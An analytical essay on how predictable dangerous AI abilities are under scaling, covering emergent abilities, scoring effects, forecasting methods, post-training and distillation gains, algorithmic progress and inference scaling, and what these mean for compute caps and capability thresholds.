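A new model's abilities are hardest to predict when the current model lacks them altogether, because there is no trend to extend. If dangerous abilities often arrive this way, a developer can scale up a model modestly, test carefully before and after, and still be surprised. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how common such surprises are and how many of them result from the way people score tests.

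*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. One of its examples is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and the smaller versions scored close to zero even as training compute grew by several factors of ten. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, scored sharply higher. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump only at about 10^23 FLOP, so the compute at which an ability appears also depends on the model.

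Another example is a task in which a model judges whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and its developers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with a broadly similar design, so even GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw. But the largest PaLM model used roughly ten times as much compute as the next largest, so the results can't show whether the ability jumped or improved steadily in between.

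### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^L. For a task of 20 steps:

| Success at each step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
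|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the whole task | 1% | 4% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy per step from 80 to 95 percent raises its success rate on the whole task from about 1 percent to 36 percent. A small test exaggerates this effect, because a tester who gives the weaker model 50 attempts will more often than not see no successes and may conclude that the model can't do the task.

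Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method explained the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability. They kept the models' answers but, instead of marking each one right or wrong, measured how much of it was wrong. The jump became a smooth improvement. They then asked many more questions and found that even the smallest models got exact answers more often than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, had appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

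This explains the curves well, but it offers little reassurance to someone who cares about the whole task. Even if an AI's skill at each step of a break-in rose smoothly, a bank's main concern is that attacks which used to fail 99 times in 100 now succeed a third of the time. Snell, Wallace and colleagues likewise say in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing in many practical and policy settings.

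The scoring argument does help testers who can measure each step separately, because performance on individual steps improves before the overall score does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. If AISI had counted only completed attacks, a model that always failed at the 30th step would have scored the same as one that always failed at the second.

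Partial credit can mislead in the other direction, because a score can rise while a model is still guessing. On a question with four options, a small model might give each option a probability of 5 percent and put the rest on irrelevant text, while a larger model gives each option 25 percent. The probability of the right answer is five times higher, but both models are guessing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises this objection and argues that a good score must measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. Snell and colleagues also used a smoother score on two standard benchmarks and still saw models stay at chance up to a certain point and then improve.

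### Different outcomes from the same recipe

Scaling charts usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one for models that could do the longer sums and one for models that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. The clusters also appeared with a continuous measure of error.

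Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and scrambled its last layers 80 times. They retrained each copy on news text mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice exam questions. The copies' scores fell into two clusters. One was near zero because those copies never learned to answer in the required format. The other was at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached at least 25 percent on the same data. Answering in the right format is a simple skill, and these models are tiny by current standards. No one knows whether the same spread exists in frontier models, because developers rarely repeat a training run at that scale.

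If it does, a compute cap has a problem that more careful measurement would not solve. Suppose that 20 percent of runs at a certain size gain a dangerous ability, and 80 percent of runs at four times that size. A regulator who saw one model fail at the smaller size and one succeed at the larger might set the cap between them. If ten developers then trained models at the permitted size, the chance that at least one would have the ability is

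1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent.

A test still shows what a particular model can do. It shows much less about other models of the same size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness within a single training run. They used Pythia, a set of small open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds at each size. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but the timing varied by seed. When a model learned it, the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, the copies were 1,000 steps apart, less than 1 percent of the 143,000-step run.

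The cause was a change in attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers inserted the attention patterns from the first successful copy into the copy just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. It had scored close to zero on the test even though it lacked only one component. Staged scaling depends on checks of partly trained models, and this kind of change can happen undetected between two checks.

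### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the emergence of an ability from models that did not yet have it. A model that fails at a task when given only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning on several hundred, and with more fine-tuning examples, weaker models can succeed. The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and recorded where the ability appeared for each amount. They then extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to forecast where the ability would appear without fine-tuning, and checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

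The forecasts were accurate on all four benchmarks. The researchers then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked.

| Benchmark | Task | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
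| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times ahead |

Forecasting is far easier once an ability has begun to appear. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's prediction of performance on such abilities with 1,000 times more compute. They also tried their method on a hard programming benchmark, where the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Most of the dangerous abilities in company frameworks require such combinations.

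A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind an ability can do better. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each formed a component that reads the previous token, which a model needs before it can continue a repeated sequence. When the component formed closely predicted the order in which the models gained this ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with 975 steps of warning, about 15 percent of the training run. Howe then built an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else. In that language, the component's formation gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a more complete warning sign gave none.

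Howe's predictions, recorded before the data existed, are a small example of the science that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors are already known. Breaking into a network takes many abilities at once, and a developer would need a warning sign for at least whichever one arrives last.

### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Forecasts of overall capability look much better than this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and tests on a common scale and finds that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a smooth curve to the score a model can reach after post-training, given its pre-training compute. This is close to what a safety margin requires, because it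 estimates how good a model could become, not just how good a typical one is. The curve's calibration error on new models was 2.2 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a method that ignored compute.

Performance on single tasks is less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published results and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts performance with a neural network instead of a fixed formula, which reduces the average error over 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points. A low average can still include a very large error on one task, possibly a dangerous one. Errors of 1 point on 65 tasks and 66 points on the last would give about the same average.

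Average performance can rise smoothly even when each ability appears suddenly. For example, if a hundred abilities appear at a hundred different scales, the average rises one point at a time. Zhao and colleagues saw both patterns in the same 80 models, whose training loss formed a single smooth cluster while their exam results split into two groups. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, describes evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities. The split in exam results suggests that this rule can fail close to the point where an ability appears.

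Compute triggers and the fourfold rule rely on overall capability, which is predictable, but capability thresholds concern particular abilities, and a good forecast of average capability is a weak guide to those.

Another weakness of forecasts based on release dates is that they are useful only while progress continues at its old pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that it has not. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 past models, then used release dates to predict how well AI agents would do at programming, hacking and research. They warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from inference compute.

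### Two jumps in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup in September. In November GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

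The setup accounts for part of the rise. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and GPT-6 Astra scored from 38.6 to 62.7 percent as ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to the maximum. Astra scored 99.9 percent on an alternative setup that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier finding, in July, that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. With those changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level on the standard setup. So some of the ability was there before the standard score showed it. Even tripled, though, Sol's score was not near 62.7 percent, and most of the improvement probably came from the model.

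The second jump was in hacking. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and, unlike its earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

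| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not necessarily do this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. These conditions make the result a poor guide to attacks on real companies, but they explain less of the difference between Sol and Astra, which is the evidence relevant to sudden capabilities. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to withstand attack for much longer.

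A graded test shows a smaller change between the same two models. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty, and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent). That increase is large, but much smaller than a change from never succeeding to always succeeding. Schaeffer and colleagues would expect a graded measure to show a smaller jump than an all-or-nothing one.

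All-or-nothing scoring may not fully explain sudden gains, though. According to Constantin, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The formula p^L assumes that one mistake ends the attempt. If a model that succeeds at 80 percent of steps learns to notice a failure and try once more, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, its success rate per step rises to 96 percent. Its first attempts are no better than before, so a tester who had measured only those would have had no warning that its chance of completing 20 steps would rise from about 1 percent to 44 percent.

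Both jumps are between released models, not closely spaced training runs. They show that an ability can go from absent to reliable within one product generation, as the larger-than-usual step to Mythos Preview also suggested. The same change might not have happened within a fourfold or twofold step, and tests of partly trained versions might have shown steadier improvement.

### How large a step the evidence supports

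Snell and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct estimate. Their forecasts reached 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in training compute, depending on the task, so a developer that wanted a forecast to hold for all four tasks could only about double its training compute before testing again. Anthropic's former fourfold interval would have been too long for two of the tasks and very slightly too long for a third. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate ordinary progress, it doubles in a little under four months. At twice that pace, it doubles in a little under two months, which is less than the shortest interval between Anthropic's current risk reports.

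Even the twofold figure is optimistic, because it comes from small models that shared one design and differed mainly in size and amount of training, and from abilities that researchers already knew would appear. A new training method introduced between two models could make the forecast wrong. Outcomes also vary with the random seed, so a model could, in rare cases, succeed early after a step of any size.

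A developer can compensate with a wider margin. It could treat a dangerous ability as present once a fine-tuned version of the current model shows it, even if the ordinary version does not. For tasks with many steps, it could base its warning threshold on the success rate at each step, counting retries. In the 20-step example, a model would reach a threshold of 80 percent per step while its complete attacks still failed 99 times in 100. If the developer waited for the first complete attack instead, the model might be much more reliable at each step before the warning came.

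## How much capability can be added without a larger training run

A limit on training compute bounds capability only if making a model more capable requires a larger training run, and often it doesn't. Developers can train an existing model further on reasoning, train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, have models write training data, or connect a model to tools. They can also find training methods that produce a more capable model from a run of the same size.

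### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise performance by the same amount. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the improvement, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

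One example is a verifier, a model fine-tuned to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It did better than a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

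When no larger model has a matching score, they interpolate. A better way of training the verifier raised a score by 8 points, while 200 times more pre-training compute raised it by 20. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
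| Web browser | more than 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Training on puzzles the model wrote itself | more than 22 | 0.04% | unchanged |
| Program that runs the model as an agent | more than 10 | none | 80 times higher |

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single figure. Their interpolation formula sometimes gave absurd answers, including a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test. Each gain also applies only to a particular kind of task, whereas more pre-training tends to help with nearly everything. But dangerous abilities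 are also specific to particular tasks, and a gain of 5 in one of them is more than the fourfold step after which Anthropic's old rule required full testing.

### Reasoning training

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, an early reasoning model at a high effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1-high 77 percent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1-high 95 percent. The writers estimate that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

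That comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not said how much compute o1 took, and the claim that o1 was built from GPT-4o is only the writers' best guess. Some of the improvement also came from o1 reasoning for longer when used. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a firmer example because its starting point is known. It scored 10 percent on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, when reinforcement learning began, and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

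Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests.

The European Union and California both count reasoning training towards their thresholds, but they weight each operation the same as one in pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 1.6 × 10^24, a fifth of that amount, for reasoning training. The total is 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. If the tenfold gain applied, the model would do as well on science and mathematics as an ordinary model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the threshold.

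A newer model can therefore use less total training compute than the one it replaces. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. This pattern may not last, because compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that growth would slow to about fourfold a year once reasoning runs were as large as the biggest training runs. A developer that uses that much compute for reasoning training will cross the compute thresholds even with a smaller model.

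### One base model, three hacking scores

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, shows how much post-training can change a dangerous ability. It has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in post-training, with substantially more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot also removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, to limit misuse and avoid extending what freely available models can do.

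Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The last two versions used nearly the same number of training operations but different data, and their scores differ by 9.5 points, so data affects ability separately from compute. But removing the material lowered the score by only about a sixth of the 57 points that the new training had added. Much of the skill probably came with general progress in programming, which a developer cannot remove without spoiling the product. Because the model is open, someone else could also fine-tune it on the missing material.

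### Distillation and synthetic data

A small "student" model can acquire much of the ability of a larger "teacher" through distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium versions of Llama 4. A full count of the compute behind a student would include training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the student itself.

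The EU lets a provider leave the teacher's training out of a distilled model's compute count, though it is usually the largest part. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators assume a saving of up to tenfold when a developer has built one model from another. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25 and cross the EU threshold. To apply this adjustment, regulators would have to know that distillation had taken place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical way to check them or to detect distillation.

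Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, so it cannot improve the most capable model in the world. If every developer had always obeyed a cap on training compute, distillation would only help small models catch up with the best permitted one. But many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already public, so a developer under the cap could use those as teachers unless a treaty also controlled their use.

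Synthetic data, or training material written by models, overlaps with distillation when a stronger model writes it. GPT-4o wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's phi-4, and writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that generating it took computation equal to about 25 percent of the pre-training budget, an unusually high share. Developers now also use models to build whole practice environments for reinforcement learning. For Kimi K2, models generated the tools, the tasks and the rules for grading them.

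When a computer can check the answers, developers can train a model on synthetic data without needing a stronger model to generate it. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions to see which worked, and trained on the correct ones. The gain was more than 22 compared with a model that had no fine-tuning on code, though it would be smaller against a stronger baseline. A computer can also check whether an attack on a simulated network worked, so developers could improve a model's hacking ability in the same way.

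The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the training total if the provider keeps the data private. This covers cases where generating the data takes a lot of compute, but it makes little difference in the puzzle experiment, where fine-tuning added 0.04 percent to the total.

### Tools and surrounding software

Tools can add capability after training. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Software that runs a model as an agent can also add capability by splitting up a task, storing notes and having the model correct its mistakes. With one such program, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at writing short pieces of code, even though training GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute.

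Compute rules count none of this, apart from any fine-tuning that teaches the model to use the tools. Counting the rest would be difficult because someone other than the model's developer may add the tools. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organizations could afford, but many people can write an agent program. Someone could therefore make a model more dangerous months after its developer tested it. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with developers applying protections at a lower level of capability than the one they consider hazardous. The size of the buffer would have to account for improvements that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic included this kind of margin in its first policy and later dropped it.

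### How fast methods improve

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. No compute rule counts these gains, and a more efficient method lowers the total a developer reports. In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for the same result halved about every eight months, which means methods improved about threefold a year.

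Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly later developers can match an existing capability, and its 60× figure is a weighted average across capability levels. Anson Ho reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and guesses tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho also accepts the criticism that the 2024 paper, on which he was the first author, assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times lower.

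A low estimate comes from experiments rather than an analysis of past models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and trained small models on up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which have produced many of the recent gains.

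### Do better methods need bigger runs?

How well a compute cap limits capability depends largely on how much methods improve at a fixed amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most historical gains from better methods depended on growing scale. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, alongside LSTMs, an older type. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run.

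Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, about 10^22 FLOP. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on training compute: the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data. In small runs, all the innovations together gave less than a 100-fold improvement. Individual improvements also overlapped, and several whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold when combined.

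If this is right, a cap holds compute constant and also keeps developers from using improvements that help only in larger runs. It makes them harder to discover too, since they may look useless in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Even a sudden leap in research by AI would then achieve little until developers had built more hardware.

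The evidence is disputed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had tested for changes of this kind in their own data and found them negligible. Ho, of Epoch AI, now thinks scale matters, but points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude from very small models. He also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

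Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would not block any of the gains they list. The cap is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget they used, so a developer could still benefit from the transformer and all later advances. Dependence on scale would make the cap more effective only against future methods that need runs larger than it allows.

### Why a lower price is not the same thing

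The price of AI is falling faster than training efficiency is rising, by most estimates of the latter. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research, calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

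The price of running a model can fall while training compute stays the same or rises. Training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with half the parameters and twice the training data takes the same compute to train. But it takes half as much compute per token to run, since inference needs about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Developers often train small models for far longer than would be efficient for training alone, because they save money on every answer. Cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower the price.

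*The Price of Progress*, also by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to remove those last two effects by using only open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. That leaves about threefold a year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A regulator who used the 13-fold figure to adjust a compute cap would probably be adjusting for the wrong thing. Low prices still matter, though, because they let more people use a model's abilities.

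### How long a fixed cap holds

If training methods become g times more efficient each year, a capped run will take log 10 / log g years to match one that used to need ten times as much compute. At threefold a year, this is about 2.1 years. A run capped at 10^24 FLOP could then reach the capability that required 10^25 FLOP when the cap began, and 4.2 years after the cap began it could reach what had required 10^26 FLOP.

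| Yearly improvement | Basis | Time for 10^24 FLOP to match an earlier 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 5.1 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess, with post-training | 1 year |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that past rates continue under the cap. They might fall, since developers would have less compute for experiments. They might also rise if AI does more of the research. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that improvements in data are the kind of progress automated researchers could make by trial and error. If the pace doubled, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, and the 2.1 years would shrink to about one.

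Governments can respond by lowering the cap. To cancel out a threefold yearly improvement, they would have to divide the cap by three every year, reaching 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. Under the MIRI draft, 16 H100 chips need no monitoring and can perform that many operations in about a week. Anyone with such a cluster could then do a forbidden run unobserved, so inspectors would have to track much smaller groups of chips, and the rules would cover more universities and small companies. Nobody knows the true rate of improvement to within a factor of several, so a government would also have to guess how fast to lower the cap. If it lowered the cap too slowly, capability would still rise, and if it lowered it too quickly, it would ban ever weaker models unnecessarily.

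The MIRI draft separately limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which would rule out some of the methods described here. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 and six times the limit. But the limit would still allow ordinary fine-tuning, which is enough for most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, and an agent program may need no training at all. The limit would also deny companies and hospitals the benefits of extended reasoning training on existing models, whether or not those models were dangerous.

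A ban on research into better methods would address the cause of the erosion, but it would also give up some of the savings that make AI cheaper for everyone. It would be hard to define and police. If Patel and Han are right that most of the efficiency gain in pre-training came from data, banning new algorithms would not be enough. Governments would also have to restrict the filtering and sorting of text, which search engines and libraries do for ordinary reasons.

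## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how long people can run the finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens, roughly 1/450,000 of the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train it. Someone with one important task can therefore use thousands of times more inference compute than usual and still use only a small fraction of the training compute.

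Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, distinguish two ways to spend the extra compute. In sequential scaling, the model works longer on one attempt, writing out more steps or revising its answer. Reasoning training has made models much better at this. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and someone or something then has to choose among them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

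1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This helps only if someone can recognize the right answer. A computer can check whether a program runs or an attack on a test network worked, but a hundred designs for a new drug would need a hundred laboratory tests. Where nobody can check the answers, the user can take the most common one, which helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

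Agents combine the two methods. A coding agent may work for hours on one attempt and also start several copies of itself to handle parts of the task or try different solutions.

### Ord's two arguments

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, set out what this means for compute thresholds in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His first argument is about inference at deployment, when people use the finished model. He offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

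effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute should perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute would be below both the European and the Californian thresholds, but it would perform like a model well above them. A user could afford such a large increase for a few tasks, which may be all that a criminal needs.

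Ord's example of a large increase in inference compute is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much on a test as o1-mini. These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either one could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase. Ord acknowledged that performance often stops improving well before that. In a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he concluded that inference complicates compute thresholds, where he had earlier written of "breaking" them. He reasoned that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, because they benefit from extra inference too.

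His second argument is about inference during training. A developer can give a model extra time to produce better answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the improved network then guided a better search.

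After 40 days and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. The network alone was about as good as a human professional, and search added more than 2,000 points without changing the network.

Most tasks lack Go's exact rules and clear winner, though mathematics and programming come closest. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no company had visibly made the full cycle work for language models, which he took as a reason for some doubt. Inference used to produce training data is also less of a problem for compute rules than inference after release, at least in the European Union, which counts the computation behind private synthetic data. No training threshold counts the computation users run after release.

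### Exchange rates

The amount of training compute that extra inference compute can replace depends on the task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most abilities, 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance usually plateaus. For mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, they estimate that 5 to 6 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute replace 3 to 4 of training compute.

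Pistillo and Villalobos took these figures from a 2023 study that Villalobos and David Atkinson did for Epoch AI, which compared techniques such as repeated sampling, step-by-step reasoning and tree search. For repeated sampling, their paper gives two results. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times the inference compute was equivalent to somewhat more than 100 times the training compute. Both results are close to Ord's factor of 0.7, but Ord relied on the 2023 study too, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

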